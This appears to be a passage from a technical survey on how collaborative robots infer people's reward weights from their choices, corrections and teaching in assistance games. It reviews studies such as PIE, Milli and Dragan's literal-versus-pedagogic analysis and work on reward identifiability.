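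A simulation in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2024) helps to explain why the prior mattered so much. In it, a person who meets a threat unprotected loses 10 units of health, and waiting for the vehicle takes 10 units of time. The non-adaptive robot gives health a weight of w = 0.5, the mean of a uniform prior, and gives time the remaining 0.5. Waiting therefore has a penalty of 5, while going in has an expected penalty of 5 times the chance of a threat, so the robot never has a reason to prefer the vehicle. A person with w = 0.7 would want the vehicle whenever the chance of a threat is above 43%. Most participants probably leaned towards protecting health, as in the informed prior. In the experiment with the uniform prior, the adaptive robot was therefore compared with robots whose advice probably seemed reckless, which makes its advantage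 less surprising.

### Which jobs the person wants to do

People also express preferences through the jobs they take on. *Learning Human Contribution Preferences in Collaborative Human-Robot Tasks*, by Zhao, Simmons and Admoni, gives the example of a person who unloads a dishwasher with a robot and would rather handle the glassware themselves. The team's reward is the sum of a task reward, a reward for each of the robot's actions and a reward for each of the person's. The rewards for the robot's actions reflect its limitations, such as a gripper that can't reliably hold smooth glass. The robot knows all of these rewards except those for the person's actions. In an assistance game, by contrast, the person alone sets the goal.

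To interpret an action, the robot assumes that the person expects it to make the best matching move. The best-case reward of the person's action is

r_best(s, a_H; θ) = maximum over a_R of the expected team reward,

and the probability of the action is proportional to exp(β r_best).

This assumption matters most for jobs that need two partners. In the simulated task, heavy objects move only if both partners choose them at the same time. Suppose the person reaches for a heavy serving dish while the robot picks up a cup. The dish doesn't move, so the person's action looks pointless if the robot judges it by its actual result. Judged by the result the person hoped for, the action is evidence that they want to move the dish.

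In practice, Zhao and colleagues simplify the formula by scoring an action 0.9 under any θ that makes it the best choice and 0.1 under any other. At β = 1, each action therefore multiplies the odds that θ is one of the values that make it the best choice by exp(0.8), or about 2.2. Like Griffith and colleagues' fixed consistency, this score does not depend on how strongly the person prefers the action.

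The update also leaves out Z(θ), the sum over the person's alternatives. So if the person picks a cup, the θ of someone who likes cups and bowls equally gets the same score as the θ of someone who strongly prefers cups.

The robot's moves determine what it can learn next. Suppose three bowls and one cup are left in the dishwasher. If the robot takes the cup, the person has to take a bowl, so the robot learns nothing about which they prefer. If it takes a bowl, the person can still choose between a bowl and the cup. One version of Zhao and colleagues' robot therefore adds a bonus for moves that could lead the person to an informative choice. This robot looks only one step ahead and drops the bonus when the most probable values of θ all predict the same action.

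Zhao and colleagues simulated 100 random combinations of rewards in a decluttering task. Both versions of the robot performed well when the simulated person expected ideal help, and also when the person assumed the robot would act at random, even though that assumption didn't match the robot's feedback model. A robot designed for deliberate teachers did better when the simulated person was teaching deliberately. The information bonus lowered the reward in the first round and didn't significantly improve the results. It was more useful in a simulated space game, where one player has to act as bait while the other shoots. If the robot immediately took the bait role, the person had to shoot, so the robot couldn't tell which role they preferred.

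In a pilot with five people, teams earned 86% of the best possible reward in the final round when the robot had the information bonus and 72% when it didn't. The figure was 62% with a robot that learned a single reward for the whole team and 48% with the one designed for teachers. Zhao and colleagues ran no statistical tests because the group was so small. The pilot justifies a larger study but provides little evidence about which expectations people have.

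### Learning from cooking actions and buttons

A person who is busy with a shared task may not have time to give much feedback. *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration* (Candon, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents PIE, a method that combines *explicit feedback*, given by pressing a button, with *implicit feedback* from the person's own work. In the shared task, a robot arm passes ingredients to a person assembling a pizza. Both know the recipe, but the robot doesn't know in what order the person wants to add the ingredients or how many containers they want on the workspace at once.

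PIE assumes that the same weights apply to both partners' actions:

preference reward = θ · φ_R(s, a_R) + θ · φ_H(s, a_H),

where φ_R and φ_H are the features of the robot's and the person's actions. A person who puts on the sauce before the cheese therefore also shows which ingredient the robot should pass first. This works because the roles are fixed and the preferences for the two partners agree. It would fail for someone who likes to work in a jumble but wants the robot to be tidy.

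PIE learns from the person's actions by treating each one as a Boltzmann choice among the actions available at that moment. The robot's earlier actions affect which actions are available, because the person can add only ingredients within reach. The model assumes the person considers only the immediate reward, so it doesn't include their expectations about the robot's next move.

For the buttons, let p be the Boltzmann probability of the robot's action among all its available actions. "Acceptable" has likelihood p and "unacceptable" has likelihood 1 − p. This treats "acceptable" as evidence that the action was better than the alternatives. If two actions are equally good, neither can have a p above 1/2, so when the person marks one "acceptable", the robot can fit that feedback better by lowering its estimate of the other.

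PIE keeps a set of possible weight vectors. After each step, it multiplies the likelihoods of all the feedback so far and moves every vector towards a higher value of this product. The vectors are therefore well-fitting estimates rather than samples from a Bayesian posterior. The robot uses their average.

| Test | Measure | Both kinds | Person's actions only | Buttons only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
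| Simulation | distance from the true weights | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 21 participants | distance from the true weights | 0.849 | 0.911 | 1.005 |
| 21 participants | robot actions that conflict with the preference | 36% | 33% | 47% |

In simulation, combining the person's actions with button feedback clearly reduced the error. But the simulated person pressed a button after every robot action and never made a mistake, and each run lasted ten pizzas. The real participants made only three pizzas and could press the buttons as often as they liked. Their weight errors did not differ significantly (p = 0.07), and actions alone led to slightly fewer conflicts than actions and buttons together. The study is stronger evidence that a person's actions are informative than that adding buttons helps.

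Candon and colleagues also ran the inference afterwards on recorded data, so participants were not in the situation that assistance games are meant to describe, where a person responds to a partner that changes its behaviour as it learns from them.

### Feedback changes with the robot's competence

If feedback depends only on the person's reward, people should correct the same mistake equally often whether the robot usually succeeds or usually fails. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*. Sixty people each supervised a robot arm for 64 trials as it tried to put coloured shapes into matching holes. Without corrections, the arm would have succeeded in 25% of trials for half the participants and 75% for the rest.

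The researchers also varied how the arm moved. *Predictable* motion took a short, efficient path. *Legible* motion exaggerated the path so an observer could quickly tell which hole the arm was heading for. *Illegible* motion headed towards the wrong holes first. Ten people supervised each of the six combinations. All participants had the same goal, and they believed the robot was learning from them and that successful trials would earn them more money. In fact, the arm's paths were planned in advance, and all participants received the maximum payment.

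Wang and colleagues found that people withheld necessary corrections more often when supervising an incompetent robot (p < 0.0001) and gave more unnecessary corrections when supervising a competent one (p = 0.0171). The researchers had predicted the opposite because they expected people to distrust the incompetent robot and correct it too often. People were also more sensitive to poor behaviour from the competent robot when its motion was legible (p = 0.0015) or predictable (p = 0.0055).

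The study doesn't establish why people gave the two robots different feedback when the reward was the same. Without help, the incompetent robot would have failed in 48 trials and the competent one in 16, so some people may have grown tired of correcting the incompetent robot or given up on teaching it.

This is a problem for a robot that interprets silence as approval. Suppose its feedback model says that people correct 90% of the motions they dislike and 10% of those they like. Each uncorrected motion then multiplies the odds of approval by 9. If, after watching the robot fail, people correct only 60% of the motions they dislike, each uncorrected motion should multiply the odds by only 2.25. After three uncorrected motions, the robot would have multiplied the odds by 729 instead of about 11.

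Wang and colleagues did find support for one common assumption, that more precise corrections take more physical effort. But with the incompetent robot, this relationship was weaker for legible motion than for predictable motion (p = 0.0075). So a fixed penalty for effort, like the one in the models of physical corrections, may not suit every robot equally well.

### Preference, distrust or misunderstanding

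Suppose the robot recommends the fast plan F, but the person carries the plates one at a time. They may care more about the plates than about speed. They may instead be in a hurry but expect this robot to drop the stack, or they may not have understood the plan. A robot that considers only the first explanation will lower its estimate of w in all three cases.

A preference that the robot infers can also partly reflect distrust. In Zhao and colleagues' dishwasher example, the person wants to handle the glassware because they don't trust the robot with it. Inferring that preference gives the right division of labour today. But if the household buys a robot with a better gripper, the person may be happy to hand over the glasses, and the old preference will be misleading.

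Varying the recommendation can help separate preference from distrust. Suppose the robot recommends F one evening and G the next, and the person does the opposite both times. Under the disuse model, this counts as choosing G and then F, which makes w = 0.5 the most probable value, as in the earlier example with β = 2 and a uniform belief. But someone with no trust who always does the opposite would behave this way for any w. The two overrides have a probability of 1 for such a person, compared with 0.20 for a person with no trust who makes their own choices. The robot could also give no recommendation on some evenings, since a choice made without advice can't be a reaction to it.

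Measuring trust alone doesn't solve the problem. Bhat and colleagues asked participants to report their trust after every search, which helps determine how much an acceptance reveals. But the formula for overrides shows that, under the disuse model, an override leads to the same inference about w however low the reported trust was.

Wang and colleagues isolated the effect of the robot's record by keeping the task the same and varying how often the robot succeeded. Experimenters can also look for misunderstanding by varying legibility, or how clearly the arm's motion shows where it is going. If people intervene less when the motion is more legible, some of their interventions on less legible motions were probably based on a wrong guess about the arm's goal. The researchers also knew where each motion would have ended, so they could tell which corrections were necessary. A robot in someone's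 home might know where it was heading, but not whether the person would have liked the result.

Candon and colleagues instead gave participants a set of preferences to choose from, then used hypothetical situations to check that they understood the one they had picked. This lets researchers compare the inferred weights with a known answer. However, people may follow a preference from an experimenter's list more consciously and consistently than one they have at home.

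### What better teamwork says about the inferred weights

Of these three systems, only PIE's evaluation measures how far the inferred weights are from the true ones. The other two evaluations mainly measure trust, agreement and team scores, which can improve even when the inferred weights are inaccurate.

In Bhat and colleagues' simulation, for example, the drone's estimates of the chance of a threat tend to be near 10% or 90%. With the simulation's costs, any w between 0.53 and 0.91 favours going straight in at 10% and waiting for the vehicle at 90%. A robot with w = 0.55 would therefore agree with a person whose true w is 0.9 at both levels. They would disagree at 50%, where the robot would go in and the person would wait.

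Trust can also be low when the weights are right. Bhat and colleagues simulated a robot and a person who were both extremely cautious, and trust was still generally low. The robot planned for expected reward, while the person judged each recommendation by its outcome. When most sites are empty, waiting for the vehicle usually looks like a waste of time afterwards, even to a cautious person.

Team scores have a different weakness, because the person can make up for a badly informed robot. Bhat and colleagues suggest that scores in the human study were similar because participants could see the drone's estimate and make good decisions without the robot's advice. In Zhao and colleagues' pilot, the score also depended on how the robot planned its moves. Participants in the pilot also rated how well the robot seemed to have learned their preferences, but these ratings measure their impressions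 rather than the robot's accuracy.

Bhat and colleagues already had data for a more direct test. Before each mission, participants used a slider to show how much they cared about saving health compared with saving time. The researchers used this answer to weight the team score, but they could also compare it with the inferred w. People find it hard to state their weights, so the two numbers might not match closely even if the inference worked well. But the comparison would make it easy to see if the robot ranked cautious people as reckless.

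## Allowing for a person who is teaching on purpose

People who know that a robot is learning from them may choose their actions partly to teach it, as the person in the office-supplies example did. A robot that doesn't expect this learns less from them than it could. But if it expects teaching from someone who is just doing the job, it will infer more from their actions than it should.

### Literal and pedagogic people

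In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) call a person *literal* if they act only to do the task well, and *pedagogic* if they also act so that the robot will learn. A *literal robot* assumes the person is literal, and a *pedagogic robot*, which other researchers call "pragmatic", assumes the person is pedagogic.

In their example, a robot knows that people may walk on the pavement but not whether they may walk on the grass, and both routes are equally good. If the grass is allowed, a literal person takes each route half the time, while a pedagogic person always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. If the robot initially assigns probability 1/2 to the grass being allowed and then sees the person take the pavement, its new belief depends on which kind of person it assumes. A robot that assumes a literal person lowers the probability to 1/3. A robot that assumes a pedagogic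 person lowers it to 0, because that person would have taken the grass if it were allowed.

The full model has four layers, each built on the one before:

- The literal person makes a Boltzmann choice, P_L(a | s, θ) ∝ exp(β Q(s, a; θ)).
- The literal robot applies Bayes' rule with that likelihood, b_L′(θ) ∝ P_L(a | s, θ) b_L(θ).
- The pedagogic person earns the task reward plus a bonus, κ[b_L′(θ) − b_L(θ)], for raising the literal robot's belief in the true θ. They make a Boltzmann choice using the Q-values of this combined reward, which gives P_P(a | s, θ).
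- The pedagogic robot applies Bayes' rule with the teacher's likelihood, b_P′(θ) ∝ P_P(a | s, θ) b_P(θ).

The number κ sets how much the person cares about teaching, and a person with κ = 0 is literal. The layers could continue with a person who teaches the pedagogic robot, and so on.

On the dinner table, suppose the person clears up while the robot watches, and can use the fast plan F, the gentle plan G or the trolley M. With β = 5, κ = 1 and a robot that starts from a uniform belief, the choice probabilities are:

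| True w | Literal person: F / G / M | Pedagogic person: F / G / M |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.03 / 0.54 / 0.44 | 0.00 / 0.88 / 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.21 / 0.21 / 0.58 | 0.10 / 0.12 / 0.77 |
| 0.8 | 0.67 / 0.03 / 0.30 | 0.96 / 0.00 / 0.03 |

A person with w = 0.2 gets a reward of 0.80 from carrying plates by hand (G) and 0.76 from using the trolley (M), so when nobody is learning from them they use the trolley almost as often as they carry by hand. When they are teaching, they avoid the trolley because using it would suggest w = 0.5. Trolley use is therefore stronger evidence for w = 0.5 if the robot assumes the person is teaching. After seeing someone use the trolley, a pedagogic robot, which makes that assumption, raises its probability for w = 0.5 to 0.83, while a literal robot, which does not, raises it to 0.44.

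### Cooking with a robot that expects teaching

In an assistance game, the person's reward needs no separate bonus for teaching, because an action is already worth more if it leads the robot to help better later. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) captures this by making the person's Q-value depend on the robot's belief b as well as the state s. The person chooses an action with probability proportional to exp(β Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ)), and the robot uses this probability as the likelihood when it updates its belief about θ. Because Q depends on how the robot will update its belief, and the update depends on Q, the algorithm works backwards from the end of the task to find a Q-function and a belief update that are consistent with each other.

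Fisac and colleagues tested this in a simulated kitchen where the team scores only if it cooks the recipe the person has in mind. In one scenario, the person wants soup, but the robot believes they want salad. The person waits instead of chopping spinach. A robot that expects teaching infers that they want soup, because someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach. A literal robot doesn't infer this from the same actions.

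With four possible recipes, the success rates were:

| Person and robot | β = 1 | β = 2.5 | β = 5 | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal person and robot | 24% | 38% | 46% | 71% |
| Pedagogic person and robot | 29% | 70% | 97% | 100% |

The comparison changes both the person and the robot, so it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the robot's interpretation. The simulated teacher also knows the robot's belief exactly and shares its conventions. Fisac and colleagues point out that several conventions can be consistent. Using a red button to mean "fetch the blue object" works if both partners have adopted that convention, but fails if only one has. People tend to settle on the obvious convention, but the mathematics doesn't distinguish it from the others.

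Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made such games much faster to solve. The imaginary coordinator in the original solution has to consider every rule that assigns an action to each θ. But the person knows θ, and the plan being evaluated specifies how the robot would respond to each of the person's actions, so the algorithm can calculate the person's best action directly and ignore the other rules. With two ingredients and three recipes, this cut the solving time from 395 seconds to 0.11. With four recipes, the older method ran out of memory. The new method also works when the person makes Boltzmann mistakes.

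Malik and colleagues then paired simulated people who taught, and others who didn't, with four robots, including mismatched pairs. When the person taught, the team made the right recipe in 94% of runs with a perfectly rational person and 91% with a noisy one, averaged over the robots. When the person acted as if alone, the figures were 70% and 41%. The robot's assumption mattered less. Averaged over the different people, the two robots that expected teaching each succeeded in 77% of runs, and the two literal robots, which didn't expect it, in 76% and 66%. A literal robot that assumed the person chose perfectly still succeeded every time with a perfectly rational teacher.

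In their pilot study with real people, the robot that expected teaching also performed better, but only on the hardest version of the task. Twelve people, ten of them with a technical background, cooked with two virtual robots. The experimenters described one as a "student" that expected to be taught and the other as an "observer" that would learn by watching the person do their best. Each participant played with two, three, four and five possible recipes. The student robot did significantly better with five recipes but about the same with fewer, and its overall advantage was not significant (p = 0.08). Ten of the twelve participants preferred the student robot.

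Many participants said they behaved similarly with both robots, which suggests that people may teach even when told that the robot doesn't expect it. But they chose one ingredient at each of two steps, which makes it easy to work out what a choice would reveal. They also knew what each robot expected, so the study doesn't show what happens when a robot expects teaching from someone who doesn't know that it does.

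### When the robot wrongly expects teaching

There are two ways to be wrong about teaching. A literal robot can meet a pedagogic person, or a pedagogic robot can meet a literal one. Milli and Dragan prove that a pedagogic robot with a literal person never does better than a literal robot with a pedagogic person, whatever the task. If U(person, robot) is the pair's shared payoff, the four pairings rank as follows:

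U(pedagogic, pedagogic) ≥ U(pedagogic, literal) ≥ U(literal, literal) ≥ U(literal, pedagogic).

Two of the inequalities hold because the pedagogic robot is the best possible partner for the pedagogic person, and the literal robot for the literal person, so switching robots cannot help either person. The third holds because the pedagogic person teaches in order to do well with the literal robot, and so does at least as well with it as a literal person would.

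The dinner-table example follows the same order. The results table gives the expected log loss after the robot has watched the person clear the table once, averaged over the three values of w. Lower is better, and the uniform prior scores 1.10.

| | Literal robot | Pedagogic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic person | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Literal person | 0.86 | 1.15 |

A pedagogic robot, which assumes the person is teaching, does worse after watching a literal person than if it had not watched at all. Much of the loss comes from people with w = 0.2 or w = 0.8 who take the trolley by mistake or because it is nearly as good. A literal robot that doesn't recognize that someone is teaching still learns more than it would from a literal person.

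The proof covers any task and allows the person to be irrational in many ways, but it assumes the robot's model of its intended partner is exact and that teaching helps the literal robot. Real people can violate both assumptions, so Milli and Dragan also tested the four pairings on recorded behaviour.

### People who were asked to teach

The recordings came from an experiment by Ho and co-authors, in which 60 people moved through a grid towards a goal worth 10 points. The grid also had orange, purple and cyan tiles. Each colour was either safe (0 points) or dangerous (−2 points), so there were 2³ = 8 possible reward functions. Participants knew which colours were safe and earned two cents per point.

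In the literal condition, participants earned points only for their own moves. In the pedagogic condition, the experimenters told participants that another person would watch their route and then play on a different grid, and that they would receive that person's points as a bonus. These participants were more likely to visit several safe colours and to loop over safe tiles, which would have been a waste of time if nobody was watching.

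Milli and Dragan gave the routes to a literal robot and a pedagogic robot, using the model settings that Ho and co-authors had found to match the routes best. Each robot guessed the most probable of the eight reward functions. As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot with literal people was significantly less accurate than the literal robot with pedagogic people. But the pedagogic robot was also slightly less accurate than the literal robot with people who had been asked to teach, though not significantly. The theorem implies that the pedagogic robot should have been more accurate with these people, as it was in simulations with ideal teachers.

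Milli and Dragan's explanation begins with the people who were asked to teach but behaved as if they weren't teaching. The pedagogic model fit better than the literal model for only 70.0% of the people asked to teach, while the literal model fit better for 89.7% of those who weren't asked. In a simulated group where only 70% taught, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed.

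In another model, each person can switch at each action between teaching and simply doing the task. The best single mix for the whole group was half teaching and half doing the task, and the pedagogic robot was 97% accurate with simulated people who behaved this way. When each simulated person had their own estimated mix, the robot's accuracy again fell to 90%.

This explains only part of the result, because at 90% the pedagogic robot would still have outperformed the literal one. Milli and Dragan conclude that real teachers must also depart from the model in other ways, and that these departures harm the literal robot's performance less. They don't identify the departures, so the case for the literal robot depends on a single experiment in which people taught another person rather than a robot.

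A more accurate model of teachers may not improve the robot's estimate of θ. The half-and-half model predicted people's moves far better than either pure model, but giving it to the pedagogic robot did not make its guesses more accurate. A model can predict moves well by capturing habits that have nothing to do with θ. If everyone clears the glasses first, learning this will help a robot predict their moves, but it won't help it estimate how much they value speed.

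Milli and Dragan prove that a model can predict better than another but be worse at inferring the parameters. In their example, one model makes nine observations four times as probable as the other does, but gives the true parameters a joint probability of 0.125, against the other's 0.148. The reversal in this example depends on using a uniform prior over two parameter values, although one occurs twice as often as the other in the data. With a prior that matched the data, the better predictor would also have been better at inference. But when both models are wrong about people, the better predictor can be worse at inference even under the right prior.

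### Keeping a belief about how the person teaches

A robot that isn't sure whether the person is teaching can treat this as one more unknown. Losey and O'Malley (2019), in *Enabling Robots to Infer How End-Users Teach and Learn Through Human-Robot Interaction*, call the way a person's actions depend on what they want to convey their *teaching strategy*, φ. The robot keeps a joint belief over θ and φ and updates both together:

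new b(θ, φ) ∝ P(a | s, θ, φ) × old b(θ, φ).

To find its belief about θ alone, it adds up the joint belief over every φ.

In the dinner table example, a robot that gives equal probability to a literal and a pedagogic person has an expected log loss of 0.90 with the literal person and 0.48 with the pedagogic one. The best robot for each person has an expected loss of 0.86 and 0.41 respectively, so allowing for both types adds little to the loss. However, the robot learns little about φ from one clearing of the table. If the person uses the trolley, the robot's probability that the person is teaching falls only from 0.50 to 0.41.

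Losey and O'Malley illustrate the method with a robot that sorts screws into short and long. The person points to one short screw at a time. Some people point to a screw close to the longest they would call short, which helps the robot find the boundary, while others point to any short screw. In a simulation of 100,000 people, the robot with a joint belief made fewer sorting errors than robots that assumed everyone used the same strategy.

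Keeping a joint belief also worked even when the prior was wrong. When 90% of people pointed near the boundary but the robot started out assuming the strategies were equally common, it still came to perform like a robot that knew each person's strategy. A robot that considered both strategies but never updated their probabilities did worse than one that assumed everyone pointed near the boundary.

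A harder test used simulated demonstrations on a grid of 64 squares, with φ ranging from −1 to 1. Negative values made the simulated person favour moves towards squares with lower immediate reward, positive values favoured higher immediate reward, and 0 gave the usual Boltzmann person. The joint learner lost significantly less reward than robots that fixed φ at −1 or 1, in every combination of 4, 8 or 16 features and three levels of reliability. Losey and O'Malley also made some of the demonstrator's actions completely random, which the joint learner's model didn't allow for. Its estimate of φ got worse, but it still lost about as little reward as a robot that knew φ.

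Random actions are a fairly mild test because they don't consistently point towards the wrong reward. All of these people were simulated, and except when acting randomly, they used strategies the robot had been given. The method also assumes that a person's strategy stays the same whatever the robot does, although Losey and O'Malley suggest a forgetting factor or a transition model for people who change. Milli and Dragan found that a blended model didn't improve inference from real teachers, which is a reason not to expect equally good results outside simulation.

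### Showing the person what the robot has learned

To teach well, a person has to know roughly what the robot currently believes. The cooking models assume the person knows this. For *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment*, Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2022) instead built robots that explain themselves and tested them in a game with human players.

The player commands three robot scouts looking for a safe path across a map of 20 by 20 tiles. The scouts can also save time, investigate suspicious devices, explore more tiles and collect gold. Only the player knows the weights of these four goals, which are percentages that add up to 100. In each round, every scout proposes a move, the team explains why, and the player accepts or rejects each proposal. The scouts can propose only once per round. Otherwise the player could keep rejecting moves until the scouts did exactly what the player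 wanted, and the scouts would have no need to learn.

The player can accept or reject each of three proposals, which gives 2³ = 8 possible responses. The literal meaning of a response is that the accepted moves probably fit the player's values better than the rejected ones. Its pragmatic meaning comes from comparing it with the other seven, because a player who is teaching tends to choose the response that brings the scouts' estimate closest to the truth. The scouts multiply a factor for each meaning to get the likelihood, which they use to find a single best estimate of the percentages instead of a full probability distribution.

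Yuan and colleagues report that scouts and players could come to understand each other during the game. Several of the researchers work at the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. According to the institute's account, *Aiming to Enhance Human-robot Collaboration with AI* (2023), the scouts' estimate matched the player's values as early as a quarter of the way through the game, and players accurately understood that estimate about halfway through.

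The experimenters assigned the percentages, so they could check the inference directly. The three groups of players received different explanations, but the scouts interpreted answers the same way in every group. Comparing the groups therefore shows the effect of the explanations but can't show whether the pragmatic factor helped. Some explanations improved people's interactions with the scouts but not their impression of how well the scouts had understood them.

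### Signals that cost nothing

Solving for a consistent pair of teaching and interpreting strategies is usually too slow while a person waits. Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show that in some games the four layers of the nested model are enough. Their pedagogic person chooses the action that will lead a slightly noisy literal robot to help most, and the pedagogic robot interprets the action assuming the person chose it that way.

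Their example is a shape made of four blocks. Two are already in place, one on top of the other, and the person and the robot will each add one more. The person wants either shape A, which needs both new blocks at the side, or shape B, which needs one at the side and one on top. Someone who wants A has to start at the side, while a literal person who wants B could start with either. If the robot's prior belief in A is b, a literal robot that sees a block at the side raises it to

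2b / (1 + b).

This is a ceiling, because the formula assumes that the person never makes a mistake. If b is below 1/3, the ceiling is below 1/2 and the robot builds shape B whatever the person does. Lazarski and Fisac call this robot *incorrigible*, meaning here that no action available to the person would correct it.

A pedagogic person who wants B starts on top, so starting on the side clearly signals A. The person loses nothing by signaling, because both are good first moves for the shapes they signal. A pedagogic robot therefore becomes certain after one action and builds the right shape from any prior strictly between 0 and 1.

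The general theorem covers games in which the pedagogic person's best actions for different goals don't overlap, and each of those actions still allows the team to earn as much as it would if the robot already knew the goal. In these games, the one-round strategies are optimal for the whole task. The algorithm checks both properties, and its running time grows only in proportion to the number of goals multiplied by the number of actions available to each partner.

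The guarantee assumes perfectly rational players who share a known prior. The person can have very little to gain from choosing the clearer signal. If b is 0.1, a person who wants A and imagines a literal robot with β = 5 expects to gain only about 0.004 by starting at the side, on a reward scale from −2 to 2. A real person could easily ignore a difference that small. Lazarski and Fisac validated the method by calculation on the block task, without human participants.

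They also answer Milli and Dragan by arguing that a pedagogic robot gives people more control, even if its model of them is inaccurate, because it responds more strongly to what they do. That is true for people who know that starting at the side signals A. But a literal person who wants B starts at the side half the time, and the pedagogic robot then confidently builds A. If b is 0.1 and 10% of people want A, the literal robot builds the right shape 90% of the time for both literal and pedagogic people. The pedagogic robot builds the right shape every time for pedagogic people, but only 55% of the time for literal people.

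### When expecting teaching is worth the risk

In the block task with b = 0.1, the pedagogic robot does better on average only if more than 78% of people teach. With b = 0.3, the threshold drops to 14% because the literal robot is wrong much more often. In the dinner-table task, the pedagogic robot has the lower expected log loss if more than 62% of people teach. For comparison, Ho and co-authors asked participants to teach with money at stake, and 70% of them fitted the pedagogic model better.

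These thresholds weight every error equally. A robot that builds the wrong shape can take it apart again, but one that becomes certain a person doesn't care about the plates may break several before it learns otherwise. The more harm a confident mistake would do, the larger the share of users who need to be teaching before it makes sense for the robot to assume that someone is teaching.

Interpreting a person's actions literally is the safer default when people may not know that the robot is learning. This approach also gets some benefit from teaching, because a person who is teaching chooses actions that a robot can learn from even when it interprets them literally. If the designer has evidence that people teach in a few recognisable ways, a joint belief over those strategies is a reasonable next step.

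Assuming that the person is teaching makes most sense when they have agreed to teach, have only a few actions to choose from, and can signal each preference without doing the job badly. The designer can also have the robot explain how it interprets each action. If the robot explains that using the trolley means speed and care matter equally, someone who cares mainly about the plates knows to carry them by hand.

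## Checking whether the belief will converge

However the robot interprets a person's responses, its designer will want to know whether enough of them would lead it to the true reward parameters. The belief will concentrate on the true θ if:

- the prior gives the true θ some probability or, when θ is continuous, gives some to every region around it;
- the feedback model is right, so that at the true θ it gives each response its real probability;
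- θ stays the same throughout;
- θ is identifiable from the robot's questions, meaning that any other value would change the probability of some answer;
- informative responses keep coming.

These conditions are enough when θ has finitely many possible values. Proofs for continuous θ add technical requirements, such as a likelihood that changes smoothly with θ.

### Adding up the evidence

Suppose the true w is 0.8, β is 2, and the robot repeatedly asks the person to choose between the fast plan F and the gentle plan G. Each answer multiplies the odds of w = 0.8 against w = 0.5 by a ratio of likelihoods. In logarithms, the robot adds instead of multiplying:

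log-odds after n answers = prior log-odds + Σ ln [P(answer | w = 0.8) / P(answer | w = 0.5)].

This person picks F with probability 0.7685. Each F adds 0.430 nats to the log-odds, and each G subtracts 0.770, so the average gain per answer is

0.7685 × 0.430 − 0.2315 × 0.770 = 0.152 nats.

This average is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence* between the answer probabilities at the two values of w. It is zero if the probabilities are identical and positive otherwise, so the belief eventually concentrates on the true value whenever θ is identifiable. The average gain against w = 0.2 is 0.644 nats.

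Odds of 20 to 1 correspond to ln 20, or about 3 nats. Starting from equal odds, the robot therefore needs about 20 answers to reach 20 to 1 against w = 0.5, but only about 5 against w = 0.2. If the robot instead asked about F and the trolley plan M, it would need about 47 answers to reach the same odds against w = 0.5.

These figures are averages, and individual runs vary widely. After 20 answers about F and G, the odds will have reached 20 to 1 for only about half of people with w = 0.8. About 7% will have picked G at least eight times, which makes w = 0.5 more probable than the true value. This error becomes rarer with more answers because the average gain grows in proportion to n, while the random variation grows only with √n.

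If w can take any value, some wrong values are always very close to the true one, and these are slow to rule out. For this person, the standard deviation of the belief is roughly 0.59/√n after n answers, which is about 0.13 after 20 answers and 0.05 after 140. Halving it takes four times as many answers.

### What the answers cannot reveal

Some differences between reward functions never affect behaviour. Adding the same constant to every option's reward multiplies every exponential in the Boltzmann rule by the same factor, which cancels.

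The scale of the reward is also hidden when β is unknown, because β and the reward appear only as a product. Doubling every weight and halving β changes no probability. In the table-clearing example, the two weights add up to 1, which fixes the scale, but answers about F and G still depend only on β(2w − 1). Three people with w = 0.8 and β = 2, w = 0.65 and β = 4, and w = 0.575 and β = 8 would all pick F 77% of the time. A robot that does not know β could not tell them apart by asking about F and G, no matter how many times it asked.

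A third ambiguity, *potential shaping*, arises when the person acts step by step. For any function Υ that assigns a number to each state, adding γΥ(next state) − Υ(current state) to the reward of every step does not change the best behaviour, where γ is the discount factor. For example, if Υ is higher nearer the sink, this adds a bonus for each step towards the sink and removes that bonus for each step away.

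Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe everything that remains unknown when an observer has watched one person in one setting for an unlimited time. Their person earns a bonus for keeping choices varied, which makes Boltzmann choice the optimal behaviour. If π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s, the rewards consistent with it are exactly

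R(s, a) = (1/β) ln π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × (expected v of the next state),

where v can be any function of the state. Each choice of v gives a different reward function that explains the behaviour perfectly, and v is then the value that the person places on being in each state.

With 100 states and 4 actions, for example, there are 400 rewards to find. The four action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the person's behaviour gives only 300 independent numbers and leaves 100 rewards undetermined, one per state. If v is zero everywhere, the person enjoys each action for its own sake. Someone walking to the sink may like walking in that direction, or may put up with the walk to reach the sink, and their behaviour in this kitchen can't distinguish the two explanations.

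### Changing the setting

Moving the sink would distinguish the two rewards, because a person who wants to reach the sink will change direction, while a person who likes the walk will not. Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this idea. An observer who knows the behaviour that the same reward produces in two settings, with different transition rules or discount factors, can identify the reward up to a constant if the two settings differ enough. This means that no non-constant v in one setting can match a v in the other, which usually requires actions with varied effects.

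This result assumes that the observer knows β and both sets of choice probabilities exactly. Cao and colleagues warn that if the settings are too similar, small errors in the estimated probabilities can cause large errors in the inferred reward. They also show that a deadline can replace the second setting. If the reward per step stays constant and the observer knows what the final state is worth, they can identify the reward from how behaviour changes as time runs out, provided the person can reach every state and their actions vary enough.

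When people always choose perfectly, the robot learns less, because their choices show which option is better but not by how much. Amin and Singh (2016) study this case in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They call the ambiguity about scale and constants *representational*, because it concerns only the units of reward and affects no decision in any setting. They call the remaining ambiguity *experimental*, and an observer can remove it by choosing new settings.

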